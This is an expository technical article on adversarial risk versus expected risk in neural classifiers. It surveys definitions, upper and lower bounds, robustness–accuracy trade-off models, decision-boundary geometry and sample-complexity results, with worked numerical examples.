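# Adversarial risk and expected risk: worst-case error in neural classifiers and why it is hard to compute

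## What expected risk and adversarial risk measure

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Its expected risk is its average loss on inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution. Its adversarial risk is the average, over the same distribution, of the highest loss that a small change to each input could cause. A network that mislabels 2% of photographs has a low expected risk, but its adversarial risk is high if changes too faint to notice could flip its answer on most of the other 98%. An ordinary test set is enough to estimate expected risk, but computing adversarial risk requires searching for the worst small change to every input, which is intractable for neural networks in general.

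Judging a decision by its worst admissible outcome is an older idea than neural networks. It belongs to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The work on neural networks starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the perturbation of an image that maximised a network's prediction error. They found that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make the network misclassify the image, and that the same perturbation could also make a different network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues combined robust optimisation with this work in a min-max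 objective, which is to choose the network's parameters so as to minimise the adversarial risk. Adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the highest loss within each input's set of allowed changes.

### Three risks and their order

Let x be an input, which is a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, y its correct label, and m the classifier. The loss ℓ(m(x), y) is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is an error rate. Training usually uses a smoother loss, such as the cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct label and has no upper limit. D is the data distribution over pairs (x, y), and its support, supp(D), is roughly the set of pairs that D can produce.

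A norm measures the size of a change to x. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the straight-line length of the change. The maximum size allowed is ε. In much of the image literature, ε is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each pixel value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

With this notation Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out three quantities:

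- Expected risk: E[ ℓ(m(x), y) ], where E is the average over pairs (x, y) from D.
- Worst-case risk: sup ℓ(m(x), y), taken over all pairs (x, y) in supp(D).
- Adversarial risk: E[ sup ℓ(m(x′), y) ], where the average runs over pairs (x, y) from D and, for each pair, the supremum runs over all points x′ in N(x).

The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that no value in the set exceeds. If some point attains the supremum, it is the maximum. N(x) is the perturbation set of x, here the points of the data's support within distance ε of x. The search for the worst point in N(x) is called the inner maximisation. In the last formula, y is the label of the original x, regardless of x′.

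Uesato and colleagues consider settings in which a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. Expected risk is a poor guide there, because a model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. The relevant measure is worst-case risk, but they see two obstacles to computing it. A naive search has to cover the whole input space, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the input dimension d. The search also requires knowing which inputs the data distribution D can produce and how to label them, which is the mapping the classifier was meant to learn.

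Adversarial risk is their proxy for worst-case risk. Off-the-shelf optimisation algorithms can search a small neighbourhood of x for inputs with high loss, and if ε is small enough that the correct label cannot change, the known label of x applies to every x′ in that neighbourhood. However, a low adversarial risk gives assurance only near a particular set of points. They still regard the local problem as a necessary step, because a model with high adversarial risk cannot have low worst-case risk.

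That last claim rests on an ordering:

expected risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ worst-case risk.

The left half holds because each x belongs to its own perturbation set, so the supremum over the set is at least the loss at x, and averaging preserves the inequality. If the set shrinks to the single point x, the two risks are equal. Peng and Yang (2025) note this for their version of the definition in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*. The right half holds because each inner supremum is taken over a subset of what the worst-case supremum covers. This argument requires that D could have produced every pair (x′, y) in the inner search, so x′ has to stay within the support and y has to be a correct label for it.

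An invented example shows how each requirement can fail. Suppose D produces only the input 0 with label A and the input 1 with label B, equally often, and the classifier answers A below 0.5 and B otherwise. It makes no errors on these inputs, so its expected risk and worst-case risk are both 0. If inputs can change by up to ε = 0.6, the input 0 can move to 0.6, where the classifier answers B but the label is still A, and the input 1 can likewise move to 0.4. The adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is then 1, while the worst-case risk is still 0. Restricting moves to the support of D brings the adversarial risk back to 0, because neither input can move. But at ε = 1, each input can move to the other while keeping its original label, which is wrong there, so the adversarial risk is 1 again even with the restriction.

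In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) consider two classes under the 0-1 loss, where an input can be moved anywhere within a ball of radius ε and keeps its label. They show that adversarial risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. If the classes are closer, even a Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible expected risk, has an adversarial risk above zero.

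Most experimental work uses the full ball because nobody has a usable description of the support of natural images. Peng and Yang can keep the restriction because they assume in their theory that the support is a cube. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how often attacks within the full ball change what an image shows. The evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes with 10,000 test images. The team's best network classified 93.68% of the unchanged test images correctly and 73.71% after a strong standard attack with the 8/255 cap, which left 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those images, and from their answers the team judged 727 invalid, meaning that the picture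 no longer showed its labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human labellers agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown.

With the invalid images removed, the network's score rises to 79.49%. The study was very small, with only three labellers, all from the research team, and the rule for "invalid" involves judgement. The count also covers only images on which an attack had fooled this one network. That attack was designed to find network errors, not changes of label, so other test images may well have undetected label-changing points within 8/255. I take the 7% as a sign that the problem is real at this ε, but not as a measurement of its size.

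### Whose label counts

The difficulty over labels is one reason why, as Pydi and Jog observe, the field has no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the versions in use by what they compare with the classifier's answer at the moved point x′:

- Corrupted instance: x′ counts as an error if the answer at x′ differs from the correct label of the original x.
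- Prediction change: x′ counts if the answer at x′ differs from the classifier's own answer at x, right or wrong.
- Error region: x′ counts if the answer at x′ differs from the correct label of x′ itself.

Uesato and colleagues' formula and Mądry and colleagues' objective both hold the label fixed, so they are corrupted-instance definitions. All the versions agree when the classifier is right about x and the correct label stays constant across the perturbation set. Otherwise, they can differ greatly.

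Diochnos and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy learning problem. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. They trained a standard algorithm that starts with the strictest possible rule, "yes only if all 100 bits are 1", and drops a condition whenever a positive example contradicts it. When the correct rule involves 20 bits or more, positive examples are so rare that the algorithm almost always ends with the rule it started with. A random string has about 50 ones, so an adversary has to flip about 50 bits to change the learned rule's answer to "yes". The rule therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change and corrupted-instance measures. But if the correct rule involves only 20 bits, flipping about 10 of them makes "yes" the correct answer while the learned rule still returns "no", so the rule is about five times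 more fragile by the error-region measure.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A learned rule identical to the correct one has no error region, so its adversarial risk is zero under the error-region definition, but it can be large under the other two. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default.

The error-region definition is typically impossible to measure in practice, because we usually have no labels for perturbed points. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition for this reason. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), by Suggala and colleagues, tries to keep the advantages of both. Its definition counts a moved point only if a base classifier, which stands in for the human labeller, gives x and x′ the same label. As Diochnos and colleagues describe it, the definition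 also subtracts the ordinary risk, leaving only the harm due to the perturbation. This is cleaner in theory, but someone still has to supply the base classifier. The fixed-label definition remains in use because it needs only a labelled test set, though it has the known defect that the CIFAR-10 labellers ran into. The rest of this text uses the fixed-label definition.

For two classes and the 0-1 loss, the fixed-label definition also has a second reading, which ties it back to expected risk. Imagine an opponent who may shift the data distribution itself, moving each class's probability mass by no more than ε. Pydi and Jog prove, under some technical conditions, that the highest expected risk the opponent can cause in this way equals the adversarial risk. So a classifier's adversarial risk is its error rate under the least favourable nearby distribution. (They also point out that for sufficiently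 odd decision regions the average of the suprema may not even exist as a mathematical object; in ordinary Euclidean space, with the usual notion of volume, the trouble disappears.)

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the inner maximisation is simple enough to do by hand. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts the sign of the total. Its margin is that total multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

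Suppose the adversary may change each coordinate by at most ε. Each coordinate contributes to the margin separately, so the most damaging change moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the change is instead limited to Euclidean length ε, the largest fall is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Other norms give the same kind of formula, with the weights measured in the dual norm. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) uses the dual norm to write down the adversarial risk of linear regression for an arbitrary norm.

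Suppose a linear classifier has 100 weights, all equal to 1, and an input has margin 5. With ε = 0.1, the worst change shifts every coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin falls by 10, to −5, so the classifier now gets the input wrong, with the same confidence as before. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from about 0.007 to about 5.

Suppose that, instead of an adversary choosing the changes, each coordinate moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, independently and with equal probability. The 100 changes mostly cancel. Their sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so eliminating a margin of 5 takes a five-standard-deviation event, in which at least 75 of the 100 changes reduce the margin. The probability is about 3 in 10 million, even if a margin of exactly zero counts as a flipped label. Someone who tried a million random patterns would more likely than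 not find none that flips the label, and could conclude that the input is safe.

With d weights of equal size, the worst change grows in proportion to d and a typical random change in proportion to √d, so the ratio between them grows in proportion to √d. The ratio is 10 in the example and would be 100 with 10,000 weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives the same √d factor between linear classifiers' robustness to random noise and their robustness to worst-case changes.

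Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed the effect on real data in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection. Its error rate was 1.6% on unchanged images and 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction given by the weights. Because the model is linear, that perturbation is the worst in the set, so 99% is the adversarial error rate on those images, not just the success rate of one attack.

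Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks have adversarial examples because they, too, behave almost linearly. This separate claim has weaker support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along straight lines leading away from an input. It found that an input and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the function, and that the function bends significantly more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear example shows how a tiny average loss and a large worst-case loss can coexist at the same input, but it does not explain what happens inside a deep network, where the inner maximisation has no formula.

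### What a sample can estimate, and what it can only bound

Expected risk is an average, so it is easy to estimate by computing the mean loss on a held-out sample, meaning labelled inputs from D that played no part in training or choosing the classifier. This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over repeated samples equals the expected risk. When the loss is bounded, a moderately large sample also makes the estimate precise. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, whatever the dimension of the images. With an unbounded loss such as cross-entropy, the estimate is still unbiased, but Uesato and colleagues warn that its variance can be arbitrarily large.

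The worst-case risk is the supremum of the loss over the support of D, so the largest loss in a sample never exceeds it and falls short whenever the sample misses the worst input. An input that D produces once in a million draws will be absent from a test set of 10,000 about 99 times in 100. The observed losses don't show how much larger the missing loss is, so no general correction can turn the sample maximum into an unbiased estimate of the worst-case risk.

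Adversarial risk combines an inner maximum, the worst loss around each input, with an outer average over inputs. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the adversarial empirical risk, which averages these worst losses over a finite sample, from the adversarial expected risk, which averages them over the whole distribution. If an oracle supplied the exact inner maximum for every held-out input, the mean of those maxima would be an unbiased estimate of adversarial risk, just as the mean held-out loss is for ordinary expected risk. The difficulty is therefore in computing the inner supremum, which is taken over a set that typically contains infinitely many points. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) notes that a related task, fitting a predictor that has to respect every point of such a set, is a semi-infinite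 optimisation problem, which is known to be much harder to solve than the ordinary version.

Researchers can bound the inner maximum from below and above. An attack is an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for a point with high loss. The loss at the point it returns is at most the supremum, so the average loss under attack (the surrogate adversarial risk) bounds the adversarial risk from below. Uesato and colleagues stress that this biases the reported figure downwards, and they call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack. A proof that no point in the perturbation set has a loss greater than some number gives an upper bound on the supremum, and the average of such bounds is an upper bound on the adversarial risk. The usual method replaces the inner maximisation with an easier problem whose optimum is never lower than the true one, and solves that problem exactly.

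Suppose an attack finds a misclassified input in the perturbation sets of 400 out of 1,000 test images, and a proof shows that the classifier is correct on the entire perturbation set of 450 others. The robust accuracy is then 60% and the certified accuracy 45%. The adversarial error rate on these images is between 40% and 55%, because 150 images remain undecided. A stronger attack might find errors for some of them, and a tighter proof might certify others. Testing them again with random noise would settle almost nothing, for the reason given in the coin-toss example. A bound for the whole distribution D also needs an allowance for sampling error. A larger test set reduces that allowance but does not close the gap between attack and proof.

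## Mathematical models of the gap between the two risks

The adversarial risk is never lower than the expected risk, so a classifier with a low adversarial risk also has a low expected risk. But a low expected risk doesn't guarantee a low adversarial risk. Suppose that inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, all with label A, and that a classifier answers A everywhere except at the points 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, where it answers B. An input lands on one of those points with probability zero, so the expected risk is 0. With ε = 0.01, however, every input is within ε of such a point, so the adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is 1.

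A low expected risk alone therefore does not guarantee a low adversarial risk. Theorists can answer narrower questions about which data distributions allow one classifier to do well on both, how much higher a robust classifier's expected risk has to be, and how many more training examples it needs.

### The boundary term

For the 0-1 loss, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial risk exactly in two. An input x counts towards it if the classifier is already wrong at x, or if it is right at x and wrong somewhere within ε, in which case its decision boundary (the place where the answer changes) passes within ε of x. These two events cannot both happen, so their probabilities add:

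adversarial risk = expected risk + P(the classifier is right at x, and x lies within ε of the decision boundary).

The identity holds for any norm, provided the label stays fixed. An adversary cannot add error on an input that is already misclassified, so the gap between the two risks comes entirely from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie too close to a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on this decomposition.

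A small boundary term does not by itself make a classifier good. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary, so its two risks are equal, but they are usually high. Zhang and colleagues use such a classifier in an example where minimizing expected risk conflicts with minimizing adversarial risk. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and alternate the labels from strip to strip. The Bayes optimal classifier follows the strips, so its expected risk is 0, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its adversarial risk is 1. The classifier that always answers "positive" has an expected risk and an adversarial risk of 1/2, and this is the lowest adversarial risk possible in the example.

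The example proves that the two risks can conflict, but it is an easy case. The strips touch, so the adversary succeeds by moving inputs into regions where the other label is correct. A model more relevant to images would need an ε small enough that the perturbation does not appear to change the correct label.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model of the gap between adversarial and expected risk. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

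When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time, more often than the strong feature's. An adversary who may change every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and its sign is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

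Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, however it combines the features, has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this adversary. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%.

The proof works because the attack gives the weak features of one class the same distribution as those of the other. Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that follow the distribution of class −1. In clean data, these inputs are members of class −1 with a faulty strong feature, and they make up 5% of that class. Under attack, they are members of class +1 with a correct strong feature, and they make up 95% of that class. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so one that is accurate on clean data must answer −1 for these inputs and is therefore wrong on nearly everything the adversary sends.

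Let the weak class be the class whose distribution the weak features follow. Let a be the probability that the classifier's output differs from the weak class when the strong feature matches that class, and b the same probability when the strong feature does not match it, both averaged over the two labels. In clean data the weak class is always the true label, so the clean error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. Under attack the weak class is always the wrong label, so the classifier is right exactly when its output differs from the weak class. The strong feature then matches the weak class with probability 1 − p, so the accuracy is (1 − p)a + pb. Since p is at least 1/2, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

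The bound holds however the classifier was found, so more data or a larger network would not help. It also falls steeply as clean accuracy rises. The limit on robust accuracy is 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier using only the strong feature attains, but it drops to 76% at 96% and to zero at 100%. Ordinary training favours clean accuracy over robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues show that in a slightly stronger version of the model, with η at least 4/√d, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) that minimises its average loss has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the average worst-case loss instead gives an accuracy of p on both.

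The trade-off depends on the fixed-label definition. At a typical attacked input in the example, the weak features favour the opposite label by odds of roughly 66 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the original label by only 19 to 1. Anyone who knew the data distribution, but not that an adversary had changed the input, would assign the opposite label. Under an error-region definition that takes the more probable label at the moved point as correct, the Bayes optimal classifier makes no errors and the trade-off disappears. Tsipras and colleagues have in mind a human judge who relies on the strong feature and doesn't notice the weak ones. Whether their theorem describes a defect in the classifier therefore depends on whether the human's judgement or the data distribution determines the correct label.

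The same pattern appears in real images, in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. After adversarial training, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that rises with ε. This result fits the model, but only for a linear classifier on an easy task.

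### Classes that lie far apart

In the Tsipras model the classes overlap, because normal distributions have no edges and either class can produce points arbitrarily close to those of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image classes do not overlap, so the trade-off is not inherent for images. They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input makes no errors even when an adversary can move each input by up to r. An input moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. Moves of exactly r can produce ties, which a slightly smaller radius avoids. Pydi and Jog's condition for zero adversarial risk, that the classes lie at least 2ε apart, is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient.

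Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four standard image collections, in the ℓ∞ norm and with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Collection | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
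| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues first set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels (three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN). Any two remaining images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so some classifier is correct throughout the perturbation set of every remaining training image. As a demonstration, Yang and colleagues also constructed neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets.

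The two theorems do not contradict each other, since one assumes separated classes and the other overlapping ones. The dispute is over which assumption fits images, and the measured distances between images are weaker evidence of separation than they look. Two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one coordinate differs a lot, and among thousands of coordinates one usually does. In the Tsipras example with d = 10,000, two inputs from different classes have about a 7% chance of lying within 2ε = 0.12 of each other in a given weak feature, so the chance that they do so in all 10,000 is below 1 in 10^11,000. Any data set collected from this distribution would almost certainly have well-separated classes, even though no classifier does well on both risks.

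Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about everything the distribution can produce, while their measurements are about finite samples. They reply that images close to another class must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. The calculation above shows that this does not rule out a severe trade-off. In the Tsipras distribution, close pairs are also too rare to turn up, but the trade-off is still severe because it depends on how much probability the two classes place in the same regions after an attack, which pairwise distances do not reveal. Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers also assigned some attacked CIFAR-10 images to a new class, which suggests that the classes people recognise come closer together than the test images do.

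### The length of the decision boundary

A third line of work drops the special distributions and asks what the boundary term is as a geometric object. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, consider two classes, 0 and 1, and write A for the region in which the classifier answers 1. They prove that

adversarial risk = expected risk + ε × Per(A),

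where Per(A) is 1/ε times the sum of two probabilities: that an input has label 0 and lies outside A but within ε of it, and that an input has label 1 and lies inside A but within ε of its edge. These are the correct answers near the boundary, so the last term is the boundary term of Zhang and colleagues in another form. Dividing by ε turns it into a kind of perimeter. A thin strip along a curve has an area of about its width times the length of the curve, so as ε shrinks, the quotient approaches the length of the decision boundary, with each stretch weighted by the amount of data along it. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) gives the proof of this limit. Minimising adversarial risk thus amounts to minimising expected risk plus a charge for every stretch of boundary that runs through the data. A stretch that runs through empty space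 is free.

The gap between the two risks depends on the norm that limits the adversary. For a flat boundary with weight vector w and an ℓ∞ adversary, the strip of points that the adversary can move across the boundary extends a Euclidean distance of ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ on each side. This distance is ε if the boundary depends on a single coordinate and ε√d if it depends on all of them equally, the same factor of √d as for the linear classifier.

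The formula also limits how much expected risk must rise to minimize adversarial risk. Let A₀ be the region with the lowest expected risk and A_ε the one with the lowest adversarial risk. The sum of the two terms is no larger for A_ε than for A₀, so any increase in expected risk must be offset by at least as large a decrease in the boundary term. The increase therefore cannot exceed the boundary term of A₀. If the Bayes classifier has a short boundary that passes through regions where data are sparse, the increase is small. In the Tsipras model, the boundary term of the Bayes classifier is close to 1, so the limit allows almost any increase in expected risk.

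When several classifiers tie for the lowest expected risk, the perimeter term determines which of them is preferred. In an example from *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, every interval from α to 2 has the same expected risk for any α between −1 and 1, and the adversarial objective selects α = −1, where the perimeter is smallest. In the extreme case, where the classes are separated, any boundary in the gap has zero expected risk, even if it nearly touches the data, and the perimeter term moves the boundary away from the data.

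Gilmer and colleagues (2018), whose work Tsipras and colleagues summarise, studied a setting in which even a small expected risk forces most points to have a misclassified point nearby. For example, suppose that all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and have the same label, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The fewest points lie near an error when the errors form a single cap. Almost all of the surface lies within a few hundredths of any given plane through the centre, so over 99% of the surface is within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 of even this cap. If an adversary can move inputs that far, the adversarial risk is therefore above 99%, however the errors are arranged.

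Images cannot have this property at the usual ε. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified about 6% of clean images and still classified 74% correctly under a strong attack. If nearly all images were within ε of every set of errors of that size, the network's accuracy under attack would be near zero.

### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) quantified the geometric account in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They compare the region A_ε with the Bayes region A₀ by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other, within a bounded part of the input space. They prove that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. So a robust classifier's boundary is close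 to the Bayes boundary when ε is small. The theorem measures accuracy by the location of the boundary, not by the expected risk.

The proof removes a ball from the robust region at the point where the region extends farthest beyond the Bayes region, by a distance D. There, the probability density of class 0 exceeds that of class 1 by an amount proportional to D, which is the gain from removing the ball. Removing it also creates a curved boundary, which adds a penalty of about εd/r for a ball of radius r. If the Bayes boundary has corners, r can be at most about D, and the gain and penalty balance when D is proportional to √ε. If the boundary is smooth, r can stay fixed, and they balance when D is proportional to ε. If D were larger, removing the ball would lower the adversarial risk, so A_ε would not be the minimiser.

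An earlier result gave the rate ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is about 0.999, which is too large to be informative. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, but the constants do. In the smooth case the constant is proportional to d, and for CIFAR-10 d × ε is about 96, whereas two images can be at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the other constants are tiny, the theorem gives no useful bound for images at the usual ε. It describes what happens as ε goes to zero for a fixed distribution whose densities vary smoothly and cross cleanly at the Bayes boundary.

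The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues prove holds for every classifier, so a more flexible class cannot remove the trade-off. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and contrast their own theorem with trade-offs among simple classifiers, but the two results differ in their settings. In the Tsipras model, ε is as large as the distance between the class means in each weak feature, and the strong feature takes only two values, so it has no density.

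*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), another preprint of October 2026, proves that some loss of accuracy remains in a setting with smooth densities. It studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network reads labelled examples of a new task, called demonstrations, and then classifies one further input, which an adversary may have moved. Its parameters don't change from task to task. In each task the two classes are normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance, and the tasks differ by a random rotation.

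Kumano proves that a network that minimises adversarial risk, given unlimited tasks and demonstrations, has a clean error that exceeds the lowest possible one by a fixed positive amount, unless all the directions that carry signal have the same variance, in which case the gap is zero. The classifier that minimises expected risk weights each direction by mean/variance, while the one that minimises adversarial risk uses mean/(variance + τ), where τ grows with the adversary's budget. If the variances are equal, adding τ scales every weight by the same factor and changes no answers. Otherwise, it shifts weight away from directions with a small, precise signal.

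An example with two features shows the size of the effect. Let the first feature have mean 2 and variance 4, the second mean 1 and variance 0.25, and let the adversary move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.89, which makes τ equal to 1. The best classifier for expected risk has a clean accuracy of 98.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.4%. The best one for adversarial risk has 96.3% and 81.4%, respectively. This trade-off is much milder than in the Tsipras model.

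Kumano takes the minimum over all classifiers, so the loss of accuracy comes from the normal distributions themselves. The part specific to transformers is that a trained one reaches the optimum. The result is also compatible with the theorem of Morris and colleagues. As the budget ε shrinks to zero, so does τ, and the robust boundary turns back towards the Bayes boundary. The loss of accuracy therefore shrinks to zero with ε, although more data does not remove it at a fixed ε.

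### What changes with finite data

A classifier with both low expected risk and low adversarial risk may exist and still be hard to learn from examples. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found distributions where a shortage of examples is the only obstacle. As Tsipras and colleagues summarise the result, low adversarial risk requires more examples than low expected risk, by a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. They add that unlimited data would yield a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

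Kumano proves a similar gap for demonstrations. One demonstration is enough to come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error on clean inputs, but attacked inputs require a number proportional to √d. Suppose d = 10,000, the class mean has Euclidean length 100, the variance is 1 in every direction, and the adversary has a budget of 98. If a classifier knows the direction of the mean, its boundary is 100 standard deviations from the mean. The adversary removes 98 of them, and the remaining 2 give an adversarial error of 2.3%. If a classifier instead estimates the mean from N demonstrations, its boundary is tilted and lies about 100/√(1 + 1/N) from the mean. With one demonstration, this distance is 71, so clean errors are still practically impossible, but nearly every attack succeeds because the adversary's budget exceeds the distance. With 100 demonstrations, the distance is 99.5 and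 the adversarial error falls to about 7%.

The gap in this example arises because the adversary's budget is almost large enough to cancel the signal, as the theorem assumes. If the adversary could move inputs by only 50, the classifier with one demonstration would keep a margin of 21 standard deviations and would need no more data.

Generalisation bounds limit how far the adversarial risk on the whole distribution can exceed the adversarial risk on the n training examples, for all classifiers of some class at once. For linear classifiers whose weight vectors have a Euclidean length of at most W, the usual bound on this excess for expected risk is of the order of WR/√n, where R is the typical Euclidean length of an input. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is at most εW√d, and this adds a term of the order of εW√d/√n. If R stays fixed while d grows, the new term becomes the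 larger one, and n has to grow in proportion to d to keep the bound from growing. For images, R also grows like √d, and at ε = 8/255 the new term is only a few per cent of the old one, so this bound gives no reason to expect that linear classifiers of images need much more data for adversarial risk than for expected risk. Bounds of this kind also start from the exact adversarial risk on the training set, so a bound computed from the result of an attack guarantees nothing.

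In Kumano's version of such a bound, the adversarial error with T training tasks and N demonstrations exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N). This bound approaches zero only if both T and N grow. The finite version of Morris and colleagues' theorem needs far more data because it assumes so little about the shape of the boundary. The number of examples has to grow roughly like ε^(−1.5d) even in the less demanding case with corners. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ε, that number has over 6,900 digits.

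Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) also established a qualitative difference between the two risks in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, a learner can reach a low expected risk by picking the member of the class that fits the training data best. Montasser and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is still enough for learning with adversarial risk, but that the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class.

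A simple construction shows how this can happen. It uses 3m inputs, all with label +1 and with perturbation sets that do not overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class has one classifier that answers −1 at a single point in each of the m chosen perturbation sets and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers answer −1 at the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. The data is spread evenly over the 2m inputs on which one of the classifiers is robust. A learner who has seen m examples can avoid classifiers that fail on those, but cannot tell which of the unseen inputs also occur in the data. Whichever classifier the learner picks from the class will, on average, be open to attack on at least a quarter of the data. The classifier that always answers +1 has an adversarial risk of zero, but it isn't in the class.

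Adversarial training chooses the parameters of a fixed network, so it can only return a classifier from that network's class. The theorem shows that this is not guaranteed to be good enough in general. It does not show that any network in use has this problem, and a class built from private points is nothing like the class of functions such a network can represent.

### From stylised distributions to real data

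All these theorems start from a description of the data distribution, and nobody has one for photographs. The quantities that decide the outcome in the Tsipras model, p and η, have no agreed counterpart in an image collection. A researcher can check whether a trained classifier relies on weakly correlated pixels, as Tsipras and colleagues did for handwritten digits, but the result describes the classifier rather than the data distribution. They note that a network may rely on such features even where an accurate and robust classifier exists. The perturbation set is also simplified, and Yang and colleagues warn that norm-bounded changes are only a small part of what an attacker could do. They also warn that curated image collections are easier than real tasks.

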